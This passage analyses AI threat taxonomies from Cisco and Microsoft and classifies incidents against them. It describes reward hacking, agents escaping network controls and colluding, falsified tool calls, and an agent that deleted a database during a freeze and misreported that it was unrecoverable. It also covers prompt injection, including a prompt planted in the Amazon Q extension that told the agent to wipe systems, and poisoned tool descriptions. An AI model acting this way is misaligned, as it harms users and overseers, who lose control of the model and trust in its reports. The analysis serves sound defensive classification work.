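Attackers can also target the system that builds the software. CodeBuild is an AWS service that automatically compiles code, runs tests and produces packages. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) describes a faulty filter on four of the company's open-source repositories, including the one for its JavaScript development kit. The filter was supposed to accept only trusted account numbers, but its pattern was unanchored, so it also accepted longer numbers that contained a trusted one. Researchers found that someone could predictably acquire such a number and gain administrative permissions, which could have led to unauthorised code in software that many other programs use. No subtechnique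 under OB-009 is specifically about build systems, although Chang and colleagues mention build pipelines in their description of the risk.

### Separate lists for MCP and the supply chain

Build systems do appear in one of two extra lists that Cisco keeps for specialists. One covers MCP and the other covers the supply chain. Chang and colleagues organise them as follows:

| List | Group | Threats | Typical content |
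|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Injection and interpretation | 3 | Misleading the model into harmful tool calls |
| MCP | Tool integrity | 3 | Malicious or spoofed tools in place of trusted ones |
| MCP | Data exfiltration and access | 4 | Unauthorised file access, leaked secrets |
| MCP | Execution and payload | 4 | Arbitrary or hidden code |
| Supply chain | Artifact and format vulnerabilities | 7 | Code hidden in model files or their metadata |
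| Supply chain | Model manipulation and tampering | 5 | Poisoned training data, altered model weights |
| Supply chain | Dependency and distribution compromise | 5 | Malicious packages, hijacked registries, build systems |
| Supply chain | Operational and runtime threats | 5 | Code that runs on loading, model extraction |

The groups add up to 14 MCP threats and 22 supply-chain threats, but the text lists six threats in the last group, which would make the supply-chain total 23. Cisco links every threat in both lists to the main taxonomy and gives signs to look for, a severity level and mitigation advice. It also lists 17 threats to A2A, a protocol for messages between agents.

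The number of threats in a taxonomy depends heavily on how finely the author divides them. Cisco lists 14 MCP threats, while the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) lists almost forty in twelve categories. Knowing that a product detects all 14 of Cisco's threats therefore doesn't tell a reader how many of the Coalition's it detects.

### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

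Amazon Q Developer is AWS's AI coding assistant. Users had installed its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

The attacker got in through a weakness in CodeBuild other than the faulty filter. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by submitting a pull request. AWS (2025) explains that if CodeBuild automatically built the request, code in it could dump the build environment's memory and extract the repository's access token. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* reports that the stolen token gave write access to the repositories for AWS's Visual Studio Code toolkit and its .NET development kit.

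SC Media reports that someone claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media they had submitted a pull request on 13 July and then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) gives the person's alias as lkmanka58. The security blog mbgsec (2025) had already traced the use of a write token through GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The archive keeps the identifiers of code changes, so investigators could still read the changes after the branch containing them was deleted.

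AWS released the tampered extension as version 1.84.0 on 17 July. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the attacker had added a function that started Amazon Q's command-line agent with a malicious prompt. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* quotes the prompt, in which the agent's goal was to "clear a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists local files, storage buckets, rented servers and user accounts among the targets of this "cleaning". The attacker did not have to write the deletion commands in full, because the agent was instructed to produce them.

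The attack failed because the malicious code contained a syntax error, a mistake in the form of a program, like a missing bracket. In AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), dated 23 July, the company confirms that it distributed the code but found that the error had stopped it from executing, so it changed nothing in AWS's services or its customers' systems. AWS doesn't say whether the error was deliberate.

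If a coding error kept the added function from running, the agent on users' computers presumably never received the prompt. The incident is good evidence that an attacker could get a destructive instruction into an official release, but it doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed.

AWS admitted that the token was "inappropriately scoped", meaning it had more permissions than it should have. The company revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to stop using all copies of 1.84.0, including those adapted by other developers.

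### Route, mechanism and effect

On 24 July, the security company Nudge Security published two alerts about the incident with nearly identical text. One was *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). The headline of the other, *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025), continued "with a supply chain attack". Both headlines are accurate, because the attacker used the supply chain to reach the user's computer and the prompt to turn the agent against its user. The intended effect, sabotage, appears in neither headline.

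In Cisco's terms, the attack looks like this:

| Part of the attack | Objective | Closest lower-level entry | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route: an official release carries the attacker's code | Supply Chain Compromise | Malicious Package / Tool Injection | Succeeded |
| Mechanism: a prompt gives the agent the attacker's goal | Goal Hijacking | Direct Prompt Injection or Goal Manipulation | Distributed but did not run |
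| Effect: the agent deletes files and cloud resources | Sabotage / Integrity Degradation | None for deletion | Did not happen |

The second row is debatable because the extension would have started the agent with the malicious goal, so there was no earlier task to divert it from. It still counts as hijacking in a broader sense, since the agent's job is to help the developer who installed it. The prompt was closer to direct than indirect injection because the added code would have passed it to the agent as an instruction rather than leaving it in a file for the agent to find.

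Deleting someone's files, the example in the last row, is an obvious case of sabotage, but no technique under OB-007 covers it. Those techniques concern reasoning, memory, data sources and tokens. An analyst would have to classify the attack by objective alone, or borrow an entry such as Unsafe System / Browser / File Execution from Action-Space and Integration Abuse (OB-012). ATLAS, by contrast, has a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools.

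Johnivan reports that the hacker wanted to warn users about the product's security flaws. If so, the ultimate goal was publicity, which is not among the 19 objectives, and deletion was only the task given in the prompt. Defenders will usually have to classify malicious code by its visible goal, because they can't verify a motive that an attacker gives to a journalist.

Any of the three categories can also be the means in one attack and the result in another. In the Cline incident, goal hijacking helped cause a supply-chain compromise. Each can occur without the others. A poisoned package can steal passwords without involving a model, and a false note can spoil an agent's work while the agent keeps to its assigned task.

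Each label also corresponds to a different defence. In the Amazon Q case, a token with fewer permissions would have blocked the route. Requiring the user's approval for destructive commands would have defended against the mechanism, and backups would have limited the effect. All the repairs in AWS's bulletin concern the route, so they would not help if a similar prompt reached the agent another way.

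### One parent for each technique

Cisco gives each technique exactly one parent objective and includes the parent's number in the technique's identifier. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. One of their examples is prompt injection between agents, which belongs to Goal Hijacking but can also serve data theft, system manipulation and privilege escalation. They also note that Detection Evasion, which they place under Supply Chain Compromise, helps with nearly all the other objectives. MITRE's technique identifiers do not include a tactic, which makes it easier to list the same technique under several tactics.

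Listing each technique under only one objective affects which tests a team picks. Chang and colleagues suggest that an organisation worried about a particular objective prioritise the techniques under it. A company that feared sabotage and tested only the techniques under OB-007 would try corrupted memories and bad data, but not a malicious prompt inside a software update. Chang and colleagues also advise teams to map techniques to their own priorities and to consider attacks that combine several methods, but a team that does this has to work out the missing links itself.

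Cisco classifies the example with the false "database_query" tool as Trusted Agent Spoofing. Judging by their names, Namespace Collision under Communication Compromise, Dependency Name Squatting under Supply Chain Compromise, and Tool Shadowing under OB-012 would also fit. Analysts could therefore reasonably assign this attack to any of four objectives.

This problem appears in Cisco's own tools. Chang shows sample output from Cisco's MCP scanner for a tool whose description contains hidden instructions for the agent to read the user's private keys and send them to an attacker. The scanner labels it Tool Poisoning, AISubtech-12.1.2, which by its number belongs to OB-012, but lists the objective as "agentic supply chain compromise". That is a reasonable description of a harmful third-party tool, but a program that looked up the objective from the number would get a different result.

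An alternative is to classify every attack twice. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, sorts 507 types of attack into a grid by the attacker's target and mechanism. A written rule separates two of the targets. An attack that succeeds through harmful output is a safety bypass, and one that needs the model to take an action is system hijacking. Classifying attacks twice keeps mechanism and target separate but takes more work. The taxonomy's structure settled the mechanism for 333 types, and the researchers assigned the other 174 individually, according to the layer of defence that each attack got past. The grid also leaves out attacks on training, so it would need another part to cover poisoned training data or how a tampered package arrives.

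### Identifiers with two meanings

An identifier is only useful if everyone who reads it looks up the same entry. In several places the text of Chang and colleagues disagrees with their appendix:

| Identifier | Meaning in the text | Meaning in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| AITech-1.3 | Multi-Agent Prompt Injection | Goal Manipulation |
| AITech-7.3 | Token Source Manipulation | Data Source Abuse and Manipulation |
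| OB-002 | Data theft | Jailbreak |
| OB-005 | System manipulation | Persistence |

These look like leftovers from earlier drafts, and Cisco could easily correct them. Until it does, a red team that relied on the text and reported a successful attack under AITech-1.3 would mean that one agent had passed a malicious instruction to another, but a colleague who checked the appendix would read the code as a different problem. Cisco has since given OB-002 yet another meaning by assigning the number to a new objective in its 2026 revision.

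Chang's conference slides contain more numbering inconsistencies. In one table 9.1.3 means unauthorised network access, as it does in the report, but in another it means code obfuscation. Tool Shadowing is 12.1.5 instead of 12.1.4. Chang and colleagues refer readers to an online edition, Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, which Cisco plans to update regularly. Until the numbering is stable, an incident record should include the entry's name and the taxonomy version as well as the number.

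### Cisco's table of rival frameworks

Chang and colleagues call their framework "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date". They support this with a table that rates it against four alternatives: the attack taxonomy of the American standards agency NIST, the lists of the software-security non-profit OWASP, guidelines from AI companies, and ATLAS. The table has seven rows, including content safety, supply chain and "unified integration". Cisco's framework gets a "Yes" in all seven, and no alternative gets more than one.

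Cisco chose both the rows of the comparison table and the ratings, and several rows match its own design principles. An appendix discusses each rival framework's strengths and weaknesses but doesn't define thresholds for "Yes", "Partial" or "No", so an outsider can't repeat the assessment. The team knows the field, and Chang lists joint projects with NIST, MITRE and OWASP among its experience. But the team was also launching a framework that Cisco had built into its commercial security product.

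At least one rating was already out of date when the table was published. The table gives ATLAS a "No" for "multi-agent/tools", but MITRE had added techniques for agents' tools three months earlier, in September 2025. Chang repeated the rating in 2026. Cisco has a stronger case on attacks that involve several agents, though ATLAS has some coverage of those too. In the ATLAS technique LLM Prompt Self-Replication, an injected prompt makes a model repeat the prompt in its output, which spreads it to other models. Cisco has a wider range of entries, including injection across multiple agents, the introduction of a rogue agent and jailbreaks in which several agents collaborate.

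## Cisco's 2026 revision: overlapping labels and agents without an attacker

About nine months after launching its taxonomy, Cisco published version 2, which moves jailbreaks into Goal Hijacking and adds an objective for agents that go wrong without an attacker.

### One category for prompt injection and jailbreaks

In version 1, Jailbreak was a separate objective from Goal Hijacking, which covered prompt injection. Persuading a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon is clearly a jailbreak, and hiding instructions in a bug report is clearly prompt injection, but some attacks fit both labels. For example, a user might tell a shop's chatbot to forget its instructions and play a character who has no rules. The message overrides the shop's instructions, like an injection, and is also meant to get past the model's safety rules, like a jailbreak.

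Cisco argues that five researchers would probably disagree about how to classify the hardest attacks. Such disagreement affects detectors because developers train them on labelled examples. If half of the role-play messages carry one label and half carry the other, the detector has to learn a difference that isn't in the text. Cisco gives no figures for how often its labellers disagreed about these two categories, so it is hard to judge how much the merger will help.

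The techniques under Goal Hijacking still differ by the source of the malicious input and by the defences they require. An analyst working at that level can separate a message typed by a user from an instruction hidden in a web page.

The difference between a jailbreak and an indirect prompt injection is easier to miss at the top level, which Cisco intends for executives. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, so the operator might train the model to refuse such requests, filter its output or close the user's account. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is usually a victim, and the operator needs to find the poisoned page and limit what the agent can do after reading it. An executive who reads that 500 attacks fell under Goal Hijacking can't tell which of these defences needs money. A vendor that tests only for jailbreaks can also now claim to test for goal hijacking.

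Cisco could instead have let an attack have both labels. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Cisco researchers Berlin and Swanda (2026) found that when categories overlapped, human annotators often filed a conversation under one without considering whether it also met the definition of another. Language models that judged each category separately avoided this mistake. The same method could label the message to the shop's chatbot as both an injection and a jailbreak, though Berlin and Swanda tested it only on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime.

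### Excessive agency, goal drift and reward hacking

The new objective, Agentic Autonomy Failures, has three techniques and eight subtechniques. The bug-report agent could fail in each of the three ways:

- Excessive Agency (AITech-2.1) means that an agent goes beyond its authority, for example by skipping a required approval or using a tool outside its task. The bug-report agent might publish a fix without waiting for the human reviewer.
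- Goal Drift (AITech-2.2) means that an agent changes course on its own. It may add unauthorised work, pursue a different goal or gradually weaken its own limits during a long session. An agent with orders to fix one crash might end up redesigning the login system.
- Reward Hacking (AITech-2.3) means that an agent pursues the appearance of success, perhaps by gaming a metric or getting around a check on its work. The bug-report agent might delete a failing test so that the remaining tests all pass.

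Cisco's revision removes one difficult boundary but creates several others, because these definitions overlap too. Redesigning the login system also exceeds the agent's authority, and so does deleting a test if the company has forbidden it.

Cisco classifies an incident as Goal Hijacking if an identifiable outside instruction changed the agent's direction, whether it came from a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document. If the agent adopted a materially different goal without such an instruction, the incident falls under the new objective, Goal Drift. Cisco separates the two because they call for different defences and because investigators need to know whether somebody caused the behaviour.

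The word "identifiable" makes the answer depend on the available records. If a web page hijacks an agent and nobody keeps a copy of the page, the agent will seem to have drifted. Investigators should treat a label under the new objective as provisional until they have checked what the agent read.

The test also depends on instructions, which are only one way to influence an agent. An attacker could tamper with a company's software tests so that no honest fix passes, then wait for the agent to cheat. Cisco's wording would point to Reward Hacking because the agent was never instructed to cheat, even though an attacker created the problem.

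The new objective reuses Jailbreak's old number, OB-002, which also changes the meaning of the technique numbers under it. AITech-2.1 used to mean Jailbreak and now means Excessive Agency. Other organisations rely on these definitions. Chang, Anderson and colleagues announced that AIUC-1, an outside standard, would put Cisco's framework into practice. A compliance record that gives only the number could now refer to either Jailbreak or Excessive Agency.

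### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025), relying on his social media posts, reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was not supposed to change the production system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

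The agent also told Lemkin that he could not reverse the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

The agent had no known outside instruction to delete anything, and Lemkin had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Cisco classifies the incident as Excessive Agency because the agent exceeded its authority and ignored a stop condition. The incident arguably also fits Goal Drift, whose definition includes an agent that weakens its own stop conditions over a long session, and Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his experiment.

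The public evidence can't settle this. It consists largely of Lemkin's posts and the agent's answers when he asked what it had done. Those answers deserve little weight, since the agent was wrong about the rollback and language models can give plausible but wrong explanations of their own actions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software weakness. According to its technical report, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents got around the controls on their internet access and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026.

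*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of the agents' motive. The three researchers investigated on OpenAI's premises for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

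Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets may be impossible to exploit with the intended weakness. The agents had found a way to work out the expected answers, but they assumed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

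Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues based their explanation on stronger evidence, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. However, OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact confidential material. They also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

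Cisco gives the incident two labels, Reward Hacking for the attempts to influence the scorer and Excessive Agency for the actions outside the evaluation. Using both is sensible because the two problems need different fixes. Removing impossible tasks would give agents less reason to cheat, while tighter network controls would limit the damage if they cheated anyway. The double label also fits Cisco's rule that each technique has only one parent, since both techniques belong to the same objective.

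Cisco's test is harder to apply to the individual agents. Many joined the attack after reading messages from other agents, and Wijk and colleagues say the agents may have taken some of these messages as instructions. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. An agent that received such an assignment had an identifiable outside instruction, which suggests Goal Hijacking, perhaps through prompt injection between agents.

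No one outside the group of agents instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task and joined because they expected it to help them and their "peers" cheat. This supports Cisco's classification of the incident as a whole, though an analyst who studied a single agent could reasonably choose a different one.

### An attacker objective with no attacker

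In August 2026, Cisco's web page still described the taxonomy as organised "by attacker objective and attack technique". That description doesn't fit the deleted database, because no attacker was involved. Agentic Autonomy Failures is a group of failure modes in a list of attacker objectives, so a team that counts its incidents by objective can no longer treat the total as a number of attacks.

Even version 1 did not fully fit that description, because Cisco promised in its launch post to cover content safety failures as well as attacks, and a model can produce harmful content in response to an innocent question.

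Keeping attacks and malfunctions in one list is useful because responders often don't know at first which they are dealing with. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July and connected the two a day later. Hugging Face had to remove the intruder whatever the cause. Fortune reports that one of its employees, Adrien Carreira, later told readers of the company's report that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but it had still broken in. With separate lists, Hugging Face might have recorded an attack and OpenAI a malfunction, and a search of either list would have found only one side of the incident.

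A combined list may also help when an alert seems to have an innocent explanation. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and that on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Cisco's new category might not have changed that decision, but it would have reminded them that an agent in a company's own test can be a security problem. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later described the incident as a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security.

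Some defences work against both kinds of incident. Backups and human approval for destructive commands would have helped against the malicious Amazon Q prompt and could also have protected Lemkin's database.

The argument for separate lists is that attacks and malfunctions require different investigations once the cause is known. After an attack, a company wants to find out who was responsible and whether they have other targets, whereas after a malfunction it needs to examine the model. The Decoder describes METR's proposed questions for examining a model, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agent would do something worse in other circumstances. The remedies also differ, since a company might block an attacker's account but retrain a malfunctioning model.

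Counts of attacks and malfunctions also rise for different reasons. A company that doubles its number of agents may see twice as many malfunctions even if attackers have lost interest in it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept looking for ways around the controls on them, as attackers do, so that behaviour is a less reliable way to tell an attack from a malfunction.

A single list could address most of these concerns if every incident had a separate field for its cause, with "unknown" as an allowed value. Cisco comes close by keeping failures without an attacker under their own heading, and OWASP's list of agent risks also has a category for rogue agents. But Cisco's analysts have to choose between Goal Hijacking and Agentic Autonomy Failures when they assign the label. With a separate field, they could record the unauthorised deletion immediately and add the cause when they found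 it.

### Judging the whole run

To help labellers make these choices consistently, Cisco has written a long specification for each technique, which it calls a constitution. Each one has more than 300 lines of required elements, rulings on neighbouring categories, worked examples and decisions about past edge cases. People can't remember that much detail while they work, so a language model reads the whole document every time it labels something. When models from different companies label something differently, Cisco looks for the unclear sentence and revises it.

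Many of the rulings are exclusions. For instance, under Cisco's specification for model provenance (where a model came from), two models count as related only if a chain of derivation connects their trained weights. Similar architecture or shared training data is not enough. Without that rule, a search for models derived from a compromised one could flag many that merely share its design.

For agents, the specifications require labellers to judge the entire run, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on what happened earlier. For example, a labeller who saw only a command to delete a database table could not tell whether it was routine maintenance or a serious violation during a freeze.

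The specifications also distinguish a brief deviation that the agent corrects by itself from one that continues towards harm or causes it. A deviation doesn't count as self-corrected if the user has to step in. A verified rollback can remove an outcome-based label if it fully restores the intended state, but the unauthorised action stays in the audit and incident records.

Under these rules, Replit's agent gets no credit for the recovery of Lemkin's data, because Lemkin performed the rollback himself. If the rollback restored everything, Cisco might remove the label for the outcome but would keep the record that the agent violated the freeze. A rollback would help Hugging Face less, because the agents downloaded four private code repositories and restoring the servers wouldn't retrieve those copies.

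Berlin and Swanda provide the evidence that detailed specifications improve labelling. They compared models' labels for ordinary ChatGPT conversations under short definitions and under full specifications. With a paragraph-long definition, other models disagreed with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and category. With the full specification, the more capable general-purpose models disagreed with it on fewer than 3, although the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, disagreed on up to 7.

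They also gave the same specifications to people and models and asked them to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 failed to get the same label from all three people or all three models, when the question was whether the user intended harm:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
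| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Much of the gap for non-violent crime may come from requests about piracy. Three of the four annotators did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free, even though the specification listed piracy, and there were about 100 similar cases. This supports Cisco's claim that people fall back on intuition, but also suggests that a short reminder about piracy might have prevented many of the disagreements.

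Consistent labels can still be wrong. For example, after several revisions, labeling with the harassment specification still missed 48% of the benchmark's harassment cases, down from 65%. Berlin and Swanda found that many of the remaining disagreements between models depended on how readily each model inferred bad intent from the user, which the specification had left open. They did not test any of the agent categories. Cisco has not released the specifications evaluated in the paper, so outsiders can't check the rulings in them.

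Long runs are also difficult to label. Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so Wijk and colleagues had to divide the reading among AI agents whose work they could not fully check. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, mostly in obvious small tests, so even a labeller that read a whole transcript could see a command that the agent never ran.

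## Microsoft's failure modes after a year of red teaming

In April 2025, well before Cisco's revision, Microsoft's AI Red Team listed attacks and malfunctions together, sorted by how the system fails. This first version was largely predictions. The second, from June 2026, draws on a year of attacks on agents already in use.

### How Microsoft built the first version

Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team asks how a system could fail and what would happen as a result. They interviewed agent developers outside Microsoft, consulted groups across the company, reviewed code and threat models, and tried to make existing systems fail. They also considered designs still at the research stage.

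Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) gives a different order, starting with the red team's own findings and ending with the interviews. A list that began with observed failures would be better evidence than one that began with interviews, but apart from one case study, neither account identifies which failures the team had produced in an agent.

The 27 failure modes fall into four groups:

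| | Safety: harm to users or society | Security: loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 4, such as an organisation forgetting how to do delegated work | 6, such as agent compromise |
| Older, but worse in agents | 7, such as hallucinations | 10, such as memory poisoning |

Some of the older failures may be more urgent than the new ones. Bryan and colleagues expect all six new security failures to arise in systems with several agents, so a bug-report agent that works alone mostly faces the older ones. They describe one of the older failures, indirect prompt injection (which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA), as potentially the most significant of all.

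### Failures, effects and accidents

Bryan and colleagues separately list eight effects that a failure can have. One is agent misalignment, in which the agent pursues a purpose its user or creator did not want. Another is agent action abuse, in which the agent keeps its original purpose but also carries out an attacker's task. Neither list includes the attacker's motives, such as money or espionage.

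This lets the taxonomy include accidents. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that must keep adding entries to a nearly full database deletes old entries to make room. In another, a user discussing one record says "get rid of it" and the agent deletes the whole table. When Replit's agent deleted a live database three months later, the taxonomy already had an entry, Excessive Agency, for agents that exceed their expected role.

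Some entries still describe what an attacker does. Agent injection, for example, means adding a malicious agent to an existing group. An engineer has to work out from this description that the underlying failure is that the system accepts a new agent without checking it.

### Supply-chain compromise without malicious code

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for the second version of the taxonomy. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw had spread quickly, agents that operate a graphical interface had reached production, and the red team had a year of results. MCP had also become the usual way to connect tools, and related software had 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025, a count of known flaws rather than attacks.

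The first of the seven additions is agentic supply-chain compromise. The tampered component contains natural-language instructions, perhaps in a prompt template or a tool description, rather than the malicious code found in an ordinary supply-chain attack. The agent changes its behaviour after reading the instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any program.

Suppose the bug-report agent uses an outside tool to search crash logs. Someone breaks into the supplier's server and adds a sentence to the tool's description, telling agents to include their own server's settings file with every search. The agent has to read the description to use the tool, and it sends the file. A scanner that looks for malicious code would find nothing, because the tool's code hasn't changed.

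Microsoft's incident response team warned about such attacks on 30 June 2026. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) explains that the danger arises when an approved agent mistakes a poisoned description for a legitimate instruction. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to keep a list of approved MCP publishers and servers, and to review changes to a tool's description as strictly as changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

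In the taxonomy update, Microsoft also recommends keeping an inventory of every component an agent uses, including prompts and tool descriptions, along with verified signatures and fixed versions. A signature shows who published a description and that nobody has changed it since, so it wouldn't protect against a dishonest supplier. Fixing the version would help in the crash-log example, because the agent would keep the old description until somebody reviewed the new one.

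Microsoft's contrast between code and language doesn't settle how to classify attacks that use both. The tampered Amazon Q extension, for example, contained a new function and the prompt it was supposed to deliver. Microsoft also cites, as evidence for the update, malicious OpenClaw plugins that posed as trading bots and stole credentials, which sounds like ordinary malware.

Other papers define supply-chain compromise more broadly. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) counts any malicious or vulnerable skill, plugin or MCP server, whether the harm comes through code or text. *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* (2026) extends the supply chain to the data an agent takes in as it runs, including past conversations and outside databases. Under that definition, a hostile bug report could be a supply-chain attack, and the category would include much of indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's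 narrower definition is more useful for deciding who should fix the problem, since a company can drop a bad supplier but can't stop strangers from filing bug reports.

### Goal hijacking without a takeover

The first version treated redirecting an agent as one possible result of agent compromise, in which an attacker breaks an agent's guardrails by giving it new instructions or supplying a model that the attacker controls. In the example from Bryan and colleagues, a jailbreak changes an agent's instructions so that it refuses every later request, including the next user's.

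Microsoft now says this entry did not sufficiently separate how an agent is compromised from the objective of redirecting its goal. Goal hijacking covers instructions that look like part of the legitimate task but change the agent's ultimate goal "without fully compromising the underlying agent".

For example, an attacker might file a bug report with a checklist for fixing a crash, where the last item is to replace a standard library with the attacker's own version. The agent then makes completing the checklist its goal. It edits only files it is allowed to edit, runs the tests and asks for approval, but it is now working to install the attacker's library.

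A test for agent compromise could easily miss this kind of hijacking, because the tester would look for a broken guardrail, such as a forbidden tool call or altered instructions, and find none. To catch it, the tester has to compare the result the agent pursued with the one the user asked for. That is a good practical reason for a separate category, though Microsoft cites only the difference between mechanism and objective.

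The new goal hijacking category fits awkwardly in a list of failures, since Microsoft calls the redirection a "strategic objective". It also closely resembles agent misalignment, which the first version listed as an effect. An incident can now count as both indirect prompt injection, because of how the instruction arrived, and goal hijacking, because of what it did. Microsoft doesn't say how much control an attacker needs before a hijacked agent counts as fully compromised, so analysts may disagree about that too.

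Cisco's goal hijacking category is much broader than Microsoft's. If a bug report tells the agent to forget the bug and look for passwords, Cisco would call the attack goal hijacking. Under Microsoft's definitions, it fits XPIA better because the instruction isn't disguised as serving the assigned task.

### The other five additions

The remaining categories in Microsoft's update are:

- Inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions and the agent coordinating the work believes it.
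- Visual attacks on computer-use agents, which operate a graphical screen. The attacker hides instructions in what the agent sees, for instance in text too small for a person to read.
- Session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces information early in a long session that biases the agent's later reasoning, although no single step sets off a safety control.
- MCP and plugin abuse, which exploits the way these protocols work. A malicious server might override the behaviour of a trusted one.
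- Capability and architecture disclosure, in which the agent reveals details such as its tools, the structure of its system prompt or the rules for when it asks a human.

Some of these overlap with other entries. Poisoned tool descriptions, listed under MCP abuse, are also a standard example of agentic supply-chain compromise. Session context contamination resembles memory poisoning but works within one session. *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* makes the same distinction between manipulation within a session and across sessions. During a clean-up, starting a new session should remove session context contamination but not memory poisoning.

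All seven additions concern attacks or information that would help an attacker, so users of the taxonomy still depend on the 2025 entries for malfunctions. Microsoft does regard malfunctions as a current problem. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* quotes Hayete Gallot, an executive vice president at Microsoft Security, warning in October 2026 that agents will collude "without needing to be compromised".

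### Where sabotage fits

Sabotage is not among the seven additions, and none of the 27 original entries has that name either. The nearest general heading is loss of integrity, which is part of Microsoft's definition of a security failure. Bryan and colleagues describe several ways to cause it:

| Failure mode | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted knowledge base poisoning | An employee adds praise to the feedback that an agent uses for performance reviews | The employee gets an undeservedly good review |
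| Agent injection | An attacker adds ten agents to a group that decides by consensus | The group keeps reaching the attacker's preferred decision |
| Agent flow manipulation | A prompt makes one agent end its output with a word that the software treats as a stop command | The work ends early |

Memory poisoning and session context contamination can also be sabotage if the planted material makes the agent's work wrong. The white paper's account of memory poisoning focuses on malicious instructions, but a separate Microsoft post also mentions false "facts". A false fact can corrupt the agent's work even when the agent follows its user's orders.

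Sabotage usually leads to what Bryan and colleagues call incorrect decision-making. This category also includes unintentional mistakes, so a company can't count its sabotage incidents by counting bad decisions.

It doesn't matter much to an engineer that the taxonomy spreads sabotage over several entries, because a check on what enters the agent's memory is useful whether the attacker wants to spoil the agent's work or steal email. But a company that wants to know whether its agent can resist sabotage has to collect tests from at least five entries.

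### What the testers exploited

According to Microsoft, the failure its red team exploited most consistently was bypass of human approval. The testers wore people down with repeated requests, or influenced systems that did not always ask for approval when they should. They also split harmful plans into steps that each seemed too minor to need review. In several engagements, an outside input led to serious results, such as data theft or movement into other systems, without any human action after someone started the agent.

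XPIA was the most reliable way in, and the testers frequently combined it with memory poisoning.

In the 2025 white paper's case study, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and let it decide what to remember. They sent it a disguised email with an instruction to forward messages about the company's code to an outside address. They then sent 30 test emails, ten of which concerned code and needed a reply. The assistant forwarded four of those ten, and it had not checked its memory in the other six cases.

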